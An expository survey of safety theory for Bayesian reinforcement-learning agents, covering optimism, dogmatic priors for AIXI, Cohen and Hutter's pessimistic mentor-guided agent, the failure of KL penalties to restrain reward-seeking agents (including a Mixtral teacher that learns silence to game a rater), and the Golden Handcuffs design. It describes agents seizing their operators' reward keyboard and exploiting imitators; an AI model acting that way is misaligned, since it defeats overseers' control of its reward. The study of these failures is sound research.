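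Optimism can correct a robot's mistaken fear of a sound bridge. The robot could earn 1 per trip if the bridge is sound and at most 0.7 if it is rotten, so it acts on the more rewarding hypothesis and crosses. It finds the bridge sound and collects the reward that a cautious Bayesian robot would forgo forever. If the bridge is rotten, the robot crosses for the same reason and falls in. It then deletes the "sound" hypothesis and acts optimally from the bottom of the river, so it stays well within the limit on bad steps despite the fall.

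Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge this in their 2015 article. Optimistic agents test whether a policy is as good as it might be, but not "whether something is bad or very bad", and an agent can achieve later optimality by destroying itself. They suggest that a pessimistic stage could first rule out every action that leads to disaster under at least one hypothesis on the list. The optimistic agent would then choose among the remaining actions. If "rotten" is on the list, this stage rules out the crossing, and the robot goes back to always taking the road. In the two-world example, it rules out both actions, and the agent has to reconsider them.

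### When the restriction is defensible

Leaving traps out of the prior makes sense where a fatal mistake does little harm, as when a simulated robot drowns. Kosoy observes that most methods with guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes in training are acceptable. The second assumption no longer holds once the robot leaves the simulator. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet unfamiliar situations after deployment, however safe their training was.

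Leaving disasters out of the prior also makes sense when someone has removed the traps from the world itself. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. A fenced yard can protect a robot in the same way, but only from dangers the builder thought of, such as the river. A prior that keeps only the known traps requires a complete map of the traps everywhere the agent can go. Deleting possibilities below a probability cut-off can be harmless when the possible loss has a known limit and the deleted weight is small compared with the break-even weight at that limit.

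A wrong restriction shows first in the agent's predictions. Before the robot first crosses, the designer can check what probability it assigns to falling. If the probability is zero, or if the robot predicts the crossing as sharply as a road it has driven a thousand times, the designer should be able to name the safe experience that justifies this confidence and the known connection between that experience and the crossing. If there are none, the confidence came from the prior.

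The other sign is that the agent behaves the same when the stakes go up. The expected value of crossing is 1 − w(1 + L), so when *w* is zero, *L* has no effect. With a known action worth 0.5, robots with different weights respond to a larger stated loss as follows:

| Weight on the trap | L = 9 | L = 999 | L = 99,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | crosses | stays | stays |
| 0.0001 | crosses | crosses | stays |
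| 0 | crosses | crosses | crosses |

A robot that still crosses at *L* = 999 may therefore give "rotten" a small positive weight, since the test shows only that the weight is below 0.0005. A warning sign can help distinguish a small weight from zero. The sagging plank from the earlier example would raise a weight of 0.0001 to about 0.01, which is enough to turn the robot back, but it would leave a weight of zero unchanged. An optimistic agent also crosses at every value of *L*, even with "rotten" on its list of hypotheses. The designer therefore has to inspect the agent's hypotheses as well as its behaviour to find out whether to repair the prior or the decision rule.

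## Admitting disasters that cannot be tested

A designer who does not want to exclude disasters from the prior can go to the opposite extreme and give some weight to every possibility a computer could simulate. Evidence can then always raise the weight of a computable danger, because none starts at zero. But such a prior also gives weight to dangers the agent will never test, and those weights can permanently determine its behaviour.

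### An agent that considers every computable world

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could produce. Each has a prior weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The weighted average of all the environments is called the *universal mixture*, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under it. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to study what a Bayesian agent would do with unlimited computing power.

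The length of a program depends on the programming language. AIXI's prior therefore depends on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter used this freedom to build the dogmatic prior.

### Building the dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter start with any universal mixture and any policy that a computer could carry out, such as "always take the long road". They then add one environment. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as the mixture. From the agent's first departure onward, the reward is always 0. The policy has to be computable so that the added environment can detect a departure.

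The new prior gives weight 1/2 to the added environment and ε/2 to the original mixture, where ε is a small positive number. These weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, and only their ratio of 1 to ε matters here. Every computable environment keeps at least ε/2 of its old weight, so the new prior is also universal and has all of these environments in its support.

Suppose the robot has followed the policy so far. The added environment and the mixture gave the same probability to everything it observed, so Bayes' rule leaves their ratio at 1 to ε. Rescaled to add up to 1, the two weights are

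1 ÷ (1 + ε) for the added environment and ε ÷ (1 + ε) for the mixture,

and they are the same after a million trips as after one.

If the robot keeps to the policy, it expects the same value, *V*, from both. If it departs, it gets 0 in the added environment and at most 1 in the mixture, so the value of departing is at most

(1 ÷ (1 + ε)) × 0 + (ε ÷ (1 + ε)) × 1 = ε ÷ (1 + ε),

which is less than ε. Whenever *V* is greater than ε, obeying is the only optimal action.

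With ε = 0.1, the feared environment permanently holds 91% of the weight, so departing is worth at most 0.091. A robot that earns 0.7 on the road will never try the bridge, and neither will one that earns only 0.15. Experience still shifts the weights within the mixture, which improves the robot's forecasts for the road but does not reduce the weight it gives to disaster on the bridge.

Leike later gave a version of the proof that pairs every environment with a punishing twin and moves most of the original's weight to the twin (90% when ε = 0.1). This version also works for priors that cover fewer environments, as long as they include the twins.

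*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for simulating small agents of this type, includes a test of the effect. The agent starts in the corner of a grid that contains a dispenser, which can give a reward of 100. Its prior makes it very likely, but not certain, that the neighbouring squares are traps with a penalty of 5 per step for ever, while waiting in the corner has a penalty of 1 per step. There are no traps, but the agent waits in the corner for the whole run and never earns a positive reward. The test does not measure how probable the traps must seem to keep the agent there, because the software's planner usually looks only six steps ahead. If the dispenser is further away than that, the agent has no reason to move even if it thinks traps are very unlikely.

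### Any policy can be the optimal one

The proof works however bad the policy is, and ε can be as small as the designer likes. Leike and Hutter therefore conclude that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI achieves almost the same value as that policy in every environment.

With γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps make up more than 99% of the total value. Only finitely many histories are possible in that time, and after each of them the mixture still gives the policy some positive expected value, if only because some environments start giving reward later. If ε is below the smallest of these values, the agent follows the policy for all 459 steps, even if the policy is to do nothing and has brought no reward so far. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, the result covers every deterministic policy, computable or not, since a finite table can list all the policy's actions.

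The result also affects the Legg–Hutter definition of machine intelligence, which scores an agent by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest score if the test uses a different universal prior. Under some universal priors, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

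A dogmatic prior can constrain AIXI even when the true environment is very simple and the disaster exists only in the prior. In a bandit, it can keep the agent on any arm with a positive average reward. In a small Markov decision process, it can keep the agent in any loop that gives some reward. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, the prior can hold it to a policy that gets one bit in three right, although tossing a coin would get half of them right.

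Removing traps from the prior does not always help. Leike notes that a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all connected Markov decision processes can still get stuck if its horizon does not grow over time. An agent with γ = 0.99 loses over 99% of the attainable value if it goes 459 steps without reward, even if it then recovers fully, so the threat of this punishment deters it almost as well as a trap would. If the agent's horizon keeps growing, any fixed period of punishment eventually becomes a small part of it, and Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy then approaches the optimum in this class of environments.

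### When the fear breaks

The agent may depart from the policy once it expects very little reward from following it. Suppose that floods block the road so often that the robot with ε = 0.1 expects a reward of only 0.05 from taking the road. If its mixture makes it nearly certain that a sound bridge gives a reward of 1, its expected reward from crossing is about 0.09, so it crosses. In the feared environment, crossing was certain to give a reward of 0, so a single reward of 1 rules that environment out.

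A designer can use this to measure the robot's fear in a simulator, by lowering the road's reward until the robot leaves the road. If the robot believes that a sound bridge yields 1 and a rotten one 0, the break-even formula gives its weight on rot, *w*, as 1 minus the road's reward at that point. A robot that leaves at 0.7 gives rot a weight of 30%, and one that leaves only at 0.09 gives it 91%. If the robot instead expects a loss of *L* per step in the river, the test measures only the product *w*(1 + *L*), so a large weight on a small loss can produce the same result as a small weight on a large loss.

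A very short horizon can also stop the fear of disaster from controlling the agent. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it maximizes only the next reward. Once it has learned that the policy is about to give a wrong answer, it expects no reward from following the policy and has no later rewards to protect, so even a small chance of being right makes the other answer better. The same agent would stay with a bandit arm that pays 0.3 on average, because the feared environment withholds the reward on the same step that the agent switches.

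### Would a natural prior be safe?

Leike and Hutter chose their prior to make the agent fail, and they call the machine behind it unnatural. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defends the usual universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice", on the grounds that it follows from first principles in the theory of algorithms. It describes AIXI as optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior. This is correct, but the robot with the dogmatic prior is also optimal under its own prior. That prior gives 91% to a world that punishes leaving the road, so no policy has a higher expected reward than staying on it. Preferring simple environments does not settle which prior to use either, because the choice of machine determines which environments count as simple.

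The choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction. Switching machines changes the complexity of any sequence by at most a constant, the length of the program that translates between the two. A poor choice therefore causes only a limited number of extra errors on a computable sequence. The predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can detect its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter's examples rule out any similar guarantee for AIXI.

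There is still reason to think an ordinary machine would produce much weaker fears. A program for a punishing environment has to include the policy and a rule for detecting departures from it. If this adds 20 bits, the punishing environment starts with about a millionth of the weight of the environment it copies. The robot would stay on the 0.7 road only if the punishing environment had a weight of at least 30%, so this one environment would have almost no effect. But the agent responds to the total weight of all the environments that punish an action, offset by those that reward it, and the length of one program does not give that total. The calculation also assumes that the worst reward is 0. If the agent could lose 999,999 per step and a known action is worth 0.5, the break-even weight is half a millionth, so the same environment could stop the agent.

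A designer could try to exclude strange machines by requiring short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and some reference machine. The dogmatic machine easily passes in one direction, since it can run the reference machine's programs with only 4 extra bits if ε = 0.1, and with 10 if ε = 0.001. In the other direction, the translation has to describe the policy, among other things, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. A limit strict enough to exclude every dogmatic machine might therefore exclude many harmless ones. Leike and Hutter point out that the designer would also have to justify the choice of reference machine, which raises the original question again.

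Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to remove the dependence on a reference machine. His idea was that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to emulate. He imagined a random process in which computers emulate one another, with short emulation programs more likely than long ones. If the process settled into stable long-run frequencies, these would give each computer a natural weight. He proved that no such stable distribution exists over the set of all computers. According to the abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), the reason for this failure suggests that every other attempt to remove the dependence completely must also fail. Restricting the process to a subclass of computers may remove part of the dependence, but someone then has to choose the subclass.

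Even a prior that everyone accepted as natural would leave a milder problem. Leike reports a theorem by Laurent Orseau that no Bayes-optimal agent whose hypotheses include all computable environments can be asymptotically optimal, whatever its prior. In the proof, one action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the other begins a detour without reward that lasts almost the agent's whole horizon. If the agent kept taking the detour, its estimate of its future reward at the start of each detour would fall towards zero. But the agent always gives some weight to the true environment, where it could get 0.5 per step, so the estimate cannot fall that far. The agent must therefore eventually stop taking the detour.

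Suppose the world then changes so that the detour leads to a reward of 1 per step. The agent never finds out, and from then on its value is 0.5 below the best attainable. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It arises because the agent judges that further exploration isn't worthwhile, and it doesn't require any fear of disaster.

### Forcing the agent to explore

One reply is to make the agent explore even when it believes it shouldn't. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added periods of exploration, reaches the optimum on average over time under any universal prior, provided its horizon grows slowly enough. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

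Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use a simpler form of forced exploration. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the future reward of each action without a model of the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random. Kim and Lee prove that if AIQI's prior includes the true relation between actions and future rewards, the agent's value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best value still attainable. AIXI cannot achieve this for margins below 1/4, because it never acts at random.

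For a margin of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, their theorem allows a random action at most once in 10,000 steps. With only the road and the bridge to choose from, a robot exploring at that rate makes a random crossing about once in 20,000 trips. These crossings eventually correct its belief that the bridge is dangerous if the bridge is sound, but if it is rotten, the robot falls into the river after about 20,000 trips on average. Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents in general face the same danger.

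Ebtekar and Cohen instead leave exploration to trusted mentors, who take over at random, and less often as the agent learns. They do this because AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them, a point for which they cite Leike and Hutter's result.

The problem also carries over to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies groups of Bayesian agents whose hypotheses describe their own behaviour as well as their surroundings. If each agent's hypotheses include the truth, the agents converge to policies that are each close to the best response to that agent's own beliefs. But the paper also proves that any deterministic policy can be a best response. Two delivery robots that avoid a sound bridge could therefore both be acting optimally by their own beliefs.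 Meulemans and colleagues too discuss exploration as a remedy for bad priors.

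## Acting on the worst of the likely models

The dogmatic prior adds a copy of the world in which the agent gets no reward once it departs from a chosen policy. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses almost the same construction to make an agent safe. The agent plans as if anything that has never happened might be a disaster, and a mentor can show it that some of these things are safe. This is a form of *pessimism*, deliberately valuing an action below its expected value because the agent has little evidence about its consequences.

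### Which models count

The agent starts with a list of world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how observations and rewards follow from actions. The list may be infinite, but it must include the true environment. Each model has a positive prior weight, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. At every step the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule and then plans as follows:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight.
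2. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds a fixed fraction β.
3. It works out the value of each policy under each of these models and notes the lowest.
4. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

The last two steps are the *maximin* rule, which chooses the policy whose worst result over a set of models is best. Robust decision processes apply the same rule to sets that the designer builds in other ways. Such a set is called an *ambiguity set* because the agent treats every model in it as possible and ignores the models' probabilities when it compares policies.

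Suppose the robot assigns 99% probability to "the footbridge is sound" and 1% to "the footbridge is rotten", and the road is worth 0.7. A Bayesian robot crosses, since crossing has an expected value of 0.99. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic robot also crosses, because "sound" has more than 95% of the weight by itself. With β = 0.995, it needs to include both models to reach 99.5%. Crossing is then worth 0 in the worst case, so the robot takes the road.

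Any model with a weight of at least 1 − β is always in the set, because the other models' weights add up to at most β. With only these two models, the robot therefore changes its behaviour when the weight on rot reaches 1 − β, whereas a Bayesian robot would keep crossing until that weight reached 30%. The designer still has to choose β, but the choice no longer depends on the value of the road.

The rule also works when the prior splits a disaster into many versions. In an earlier example, the bridge could fail in ten ways, each with a weight of 0.0001, and a cut-off at 0.0002 deleted all ten. The models that a pessimistic agent leaves out have a combined weight below 1 − β. With β = 0.9995, that limit is 0.0005, so the agent can't leave out all ten, and any one of them reduces the worst-case value of crossing to zero.

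### When the agent hands over to the mentor

A pessimistic agent has little reason to find out whether the bridge is sound, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand any decision to a mentor. The agent keeps a second list of hypotheses, about the mentor's policy, and updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to hand over, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their weights and calculates how much reward it would get by following that mentor in that world. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The agent draws a new amount each time, for example from between 0 and 2.

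The robot with the 60/40 prior and β = 0.9 has a worst-case value of 0.7, which it gets by taking the road. Suppose it is almost sure that the mentor would cross. If it draws "sound", the mentor's policy is worth 1, and the robot hands over when the random amount is below the difference of 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. If it draws "rotten", the mentor's policy is worth 0 and the robot carries on alone. It therefore hands over on about 9% of trips (60% × 15%). If the mentor then crosses safely, a robot with only these two models drops "rotten" and crosses by itself from then on. If the mentor takes the road, the robot learns that it was wrong about the mentor and hands over less often.

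The agent also hands over whenever its worst-case value is exactly zero. Every policy then earns nothing under at least one model in the set, so maximin scores a harmless action the same as a fatal one. To make this happen only finitely often, the designer has to keep every reward the agent actually receives above some small positive number. For example, a late parcel would have to earn 0.01 instead of 0. Only the performance results depend on this condition.

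### Why the agent respects precedent

An *event* in this theory is a set of histories that end in an action, such as all those in which the robot has just driven onto the footbridge. Cohen and Hutter's main theorem is that as β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never makes a given event happen before the mentor has.

The proof compares the true environment with a twin that behaves identically until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. To make sure the twin is on the agent's list, Cohen and Hutter include every model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers every event that a computer can recognise within related limits.

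As with the dogmatic prior, the ratio of the twin's weight to the true model's weight stays at its starting value, *c*, until the event happens. As long as 1 − β is smaller than the twin's weight, the twin is in the set, and any policy that begins by triggering the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore doesn't trigger the event itself. It chooses a policy with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise hands over to the mentor.

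The twin's weight could still become too small if misleading observations reduced the weight of the true model. Cohen and Hutter limit this risk with Doob's martingale inequality, a standard result about fair games. If *w* is the true model's prior weight, the reciprocal of its weight starts at 1/*w* and then behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, with no tendency to rise or fall on average. The chance that such a fortune ever grows to *k* times its starting value is at most 1/*k*, so the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to *w*/*k* is also at most 1/*k*. The twin stays in the set unless that weight falls to (1 − β)/*c*. The probability that the agent respects the precedent for its whole lifetime is therefore at least

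1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w).

### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and the twin takes ten more bits to describe, so *c* is 1/1024. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, 1 − β must be at most 0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 1024, or about one in ten million. The table shows how this limit changes with the length of the twin's description and the weight of the true model.

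| Extra bits for the twin | Weight of the true model | Largest 1 − β for a 1% failure chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 in 210 million |

With the values in the first row, an agent with β = 0.9999 has no guarantee, because the formula gives a negative number. The bound becomes positive only when β is above about 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts acting with much more weight on the true model.

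The designer doesn't have to list the disasters in advance. Whatever the event, the guarantee can fail only if the true model loses too much weight, so one value of β covers all events whose *c* is at least 1/1024, including ones nobody has thought of. But the designer still has to judge how hard the worst disasters are to describe and recognise. If a crossing today weakens a beam that breaks next week, the event to avoid is "taking an action that will probably bring down the bridge". Recognising this takes more computation than recognising a crossing, so the event may have a smaller *c* or fall outside the theorem's limits.

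The guarantee also covers harmless new events. The first crossing of a sound bridge is an event, and so are the second and the hundredth, although *c* tends to be smaller for numbers that take longer to describe. With a rich list of models and a very high β, the robot may need to see the mentor cross many times before it crosses alone.

Much less pessimism might be enough when an ordinary hypothesis predicts that the dangerous action will earn little reward. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operators evaluate it and type its reward into a keyboard. Two models fit its experience, one in which the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and one in which it is whatever someone types. A Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. If the first model has 10% of the weight, an agent with β = 0.9 includes it among the models it considers, and so values seizing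 the keyboard at no more than the reward it would get from dissatisfied operators. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument.

### Performance and its limits

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability 1, any amount by which the pessimistic agent's own policy does worse than its mentor's shrinks to zero over time, and so does the probability that the agent hands over to the mentor.

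If the agent kept doing worse than the mentor, it would keep handing control to the mentor, and each time it would see more of what the mentor's policy leads to. The models in its set would come to predict those consequences correctly, so the worst-case value of the mentor's policy would rise to its true value. The agent always picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, so it would then do at least as well as the mentor by itself.

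Like asymptotic optimality, this comparison starts from the agent's current position, so only the safety theorem offers protection against falling in the river.

The performance theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite-time performance bounds for agents in such general environments, apart from bounds on prediction errors. Ebtekar and Cohen later proved convergence rates for a related agent, whose caution comes from very large imagined losses.

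A computer could run the agent only with a very simple list of models. Cohen and Hutter's planning algorithm considers every possible history up to a fixed horizon. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, even two actions with two possible results each give about 10²⁷⁶ histories over the 459 steps that make up 99% of the value. Cohen notes in his thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), that the agent also needs more efficient ways to estimate uncertainty.

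*Safety cases for Pessimism* sketches a version that developers might be able to train. An adversary learns a world-model that gives the agent low rewards but must still fit the data almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this model, where it can try new actions without harming anyone. If the adversary can find a plausible bad outcome for every action, the agent can't act at all. The essay calls excessive caution a "graceful failure" and suggests being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether the agent is lying. It doesn't report an experiment, and the 2020 proof doesn't automatically apply because a learned adversary may overlook the relevant twin.

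The theorems also don't protect against a mentor who errs. If the mentor drives onto a rotten bridge, this sets a precedent without violating the guarantee. If the robot survives, the guarantee for first crossings no longer stops it from doing the same. However, the mentor only needs to act safely and doesn't have to recognise the agent's dangerous plans, as a human with a veto would.

### Doing better than the mentor

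Cohen and Hutter use a coin-flip example to show that the agent does more than copy its mentor, which a simpler imitation learner could do. The agent can choose heads, for a reward of 1, or tails, for a reward of 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so its average reward is 0.75. They prove that, for any β, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half with probability 1.

The proof relies on the agent's discounted value eventually staying close to 0.75 or above, measured from any step. If the agent alternated between tails and heads, its value just before each tails would be slightly below 0.75, because the better reward comes second. After tails, it therefore has to choose heads more than half the time over some stretch of steps. For γ = 0.99, this argument guarantees a share of heads of only about 50.07%, though the agent may do much better.

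Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains in complex environments, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. But in the examples above, the bound guarantees nothing for a 99% pessimistic agent. An agent that met the one-in-ten-million requirement would need far stronger evidence before relying on a pattern, and nobody has shown how much it would outperform a human mentor.

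The coin-flip example also shows a problem with relying on the mentor. Suppose an observer is trying to decide whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would rarely become 99% certain of a bias. If the agent runs and the suspected bias is small enough, the observer is certain to reach 99% eventually. But by the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly not take the final step itself. The mentor must therefore take it, with an ordinary flip, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to 99%. Similarly, a mentor who would never cause a disaster alone might complete one that the agent's actions had prepared. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this concern about their own agent, whose mentors also have to continue from whatever situation other policies have left them in.

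### Staying close to an imitation

Developers often train a language model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from the original predictor. This penalty is also meant to keep an agent near trusted behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty can fail to restrain a capable agent when the predictor is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy.

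The usual penalty is based on the *KL divergence*, which measures, in nats, how much evidence the agent's actions would give, on average, that the agent rather than the predictor had chosen them. If the agent is certain to take an action that the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, the divergence is about 6.9 nats. If the predictor gives that action a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite.

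But an imitator rarely gives any action zero probability. Suppose a trusted driver never crosses the footbridge, and an imitator trained on only some of the driver's trips gives crossing a 1% chance. A robot that crosses on 1% of its trips has zero divergence from the imitator, even though its divergence from the driver is infinite.

The proof that this can go badly wrong uses twins again. For every model of the driver, the imitator also includes a twin that behaves identically until some simple new event, such as the first snowfall, and then does whatever earns almost the maximum reward. Until it snows, no observation can distinguish the two, so a twin that takes 20 more bits to describe keeps at least a millionth of the original's weight. Once it snows, the agent can switch to seeking reward by any means while diverging from the imitator by a total of only about 14 nats. Most of that divergence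 comes at the start, because the imitator soon assigns high probability to the new behaviour continuing.

The same kind of twin restrains the pessimistic agent, because that agent acts on the worst model in its set. An imitator instead averages over its models, so the twin's small weight becomes a small probability that a reward-seeking agent can exploit. More training data helps very little. As the data grows, some simple events happen for the first time, but the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

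Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with public weights. They used reinforcement learning to train it to play a teacher, while the original model played the student. The reward depended on how positively another program rated the student's replies. The teacher had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to say nothing, which often led the student to say nothing too. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget early on to establish the silence, and continuing it then used little more.

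A budget of 10 nats lets an agent fully adopt behaviour that the predictor produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers are silent even that often, so the trained teacher was probably further from human behaviour than from the predictor. Another language model, comparing transcripts, preferred the original teacher to the trained one in 85% of cases for the smaller budget and 89% for the larger. The experiment supports the claim that an agent with a small budget can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would avoid. The argument also requires that policies with near-maximal reward are usually simple. The experiment doesn't test this, because silence is simple whatever the reward is.

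Their proposed remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic too, using a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of likely models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. As long as the set contains the demonstrator's true policy, the imitator gives no action more probability than the demonstrator would. An agent that stays within a given divergence of this imitator therefore stays within the same divergence of the demonstrator.

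Keeping the true policy in the set is easier than keeping a punishing twin there. If the true policy has a prior weight of 0.01 and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, the set only has to include every model with at least about 0.0001 of the weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves the same guarantee for a set of theories it uses to set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

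In a small simulation, the pessimistic imitator learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. It considered about half a million models of the employee it was copying. Over 20 runs, it asked her to make an average of 487 of the roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left. Nobody has a practical version for large language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate such a set of models, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible unless there is strong evidence that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

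This remedy also limits what the agent can achieve. In an online discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader points out that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if it involves steps they would never have taken themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could hold back a superhuman agent. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has more freedom because it can combine familiar actions in whatever way earns the most reward, but it still has to wait for its mentor to try anything unfamiliar first.

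## Making the imagined losses larger than any real reward

Cohen and Hutter's agent is cautious because it plans for the worst model in its set. An agent that maximizes ordinary expected reward can also be cautious if its prior includes losses far larger than any it can really suffer. In April 2026 Ebtekar and Cohen used this idea to design an agent called Golden Handcuffs, a term that usually means pay so good that an employee is afraid to leave.

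### A reward scale that extends far below zero

The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses may also contain a reward of −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. An agent that has been earning 0.95 per step can gain at most 0.05 per step from a new scheme, but as far as it knows, it could lose more than L. If L is one million, the scheme is not worth trying once the agent gives that loss a weight above about 1 in 20 million. This makes the agent wary of unintended ways to get reward, such as seizing the keyboard its operators use to enter it.

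Stretching the scale like this differs from changing its units. An ordinary agent behaves the same if the designer adds a constant to every reward or multiplies them all by a positive number. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) found that AIXI-like agents are an exception. Under some of these agents' hypotheses, observations stop at some point, which can be interpreted as the agent's death. The agent treats this as equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, but seeks it if the designer shifts them all below zero, because 0 is then the best result available.

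A reward of 0 is mild compared with −L, so it matters how Golden Handcuffs scores a hypothesis that stops making predictions. One variant counts every missing reward as −L. It builds on *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), which examines how an agent can treat the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next instead of as death.

### Who chooses the next action

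The agent has AIXI's prior, extended to the longer reward scale, and a list of trusted mentors. At step *t* it proceeds as follows:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a turn, that mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, with probability 1 ÷ t^(1/3), the agent picks a mentor at random, who takes over for the next ln t ÷ (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. If no such turn begins, the agent calculates the highest expected value that any policy could achieve. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action.
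4. Otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

Real rewards are never negative, so no policy can be worth −1. When the agent predicts such a value, it is giving substantial weight to disasters it has no evidence against, and this triggers the hand-over in step 3.

The random turns in step 2 instead show the agent what its mentors can achieve. Over time, they become rarer but slightly longer. With γ = 0.99, the chance of starting one at the millionth step is 1%, and it lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are still in control roughly 70% of the time. By the trillionth step, their share has fallen to about 4%. Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule to make their proofs work, and a practical version would probably need a different one.

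### Describing a moment without looking ahead

The safety guarantee depends on how easy it is to describe the moment when something happens. The *stopping complexity* of a moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the robot's history one entry at a time and halts at exactly that moment, without seeing what follows. Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced the idea in *Universal probability-free prediction*.

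In *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017) explain stopping time complexity with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the Nth exit" needs about log N bits, because it has to include the number. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver can't recognise that exit on reaching it.

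The robot's first crossing of the footbridge has a low stopping complexity. Its 5,001st trip by road usually has a higher one, because the program has to specify the number. "The last safe crossing before the collapse" is not a valid description, because the history up to that crossing may contain no sign that the next one will fail.

Few moments can have a low stopping complexity. Andreev and colleagues prove, for a closely related version of the measure, that fewer than 2ⁿ moments in any one history have a complexity below *n* bits. So fewer than 1,024 moments can have a complexity below 10 bits, however long the robot runs. Some of these will be moments when something happens for the first time, but others will be round-numbered steps, such as the millionth, when nothing much has changed.

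### Why an easily described first looks dangerous

Ebtekar and Cohen's proof builds disaster hypotheses from ordinary ones. A short connecting program can run any program for a world that fits the robot's experience alongside any program that halts at the first crossing of the bridge. It passes on the first program's observations and rewards until the second program halts, then gives a reward of −L forever.

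The combined program is also one of the agent's hypotheses. Like the twin in the 2020 proof, it keeps the same weight relative to the ordinary world until the crossing. The shorter the description of the crossing, the larger the share of weight the agent gives to disaster.

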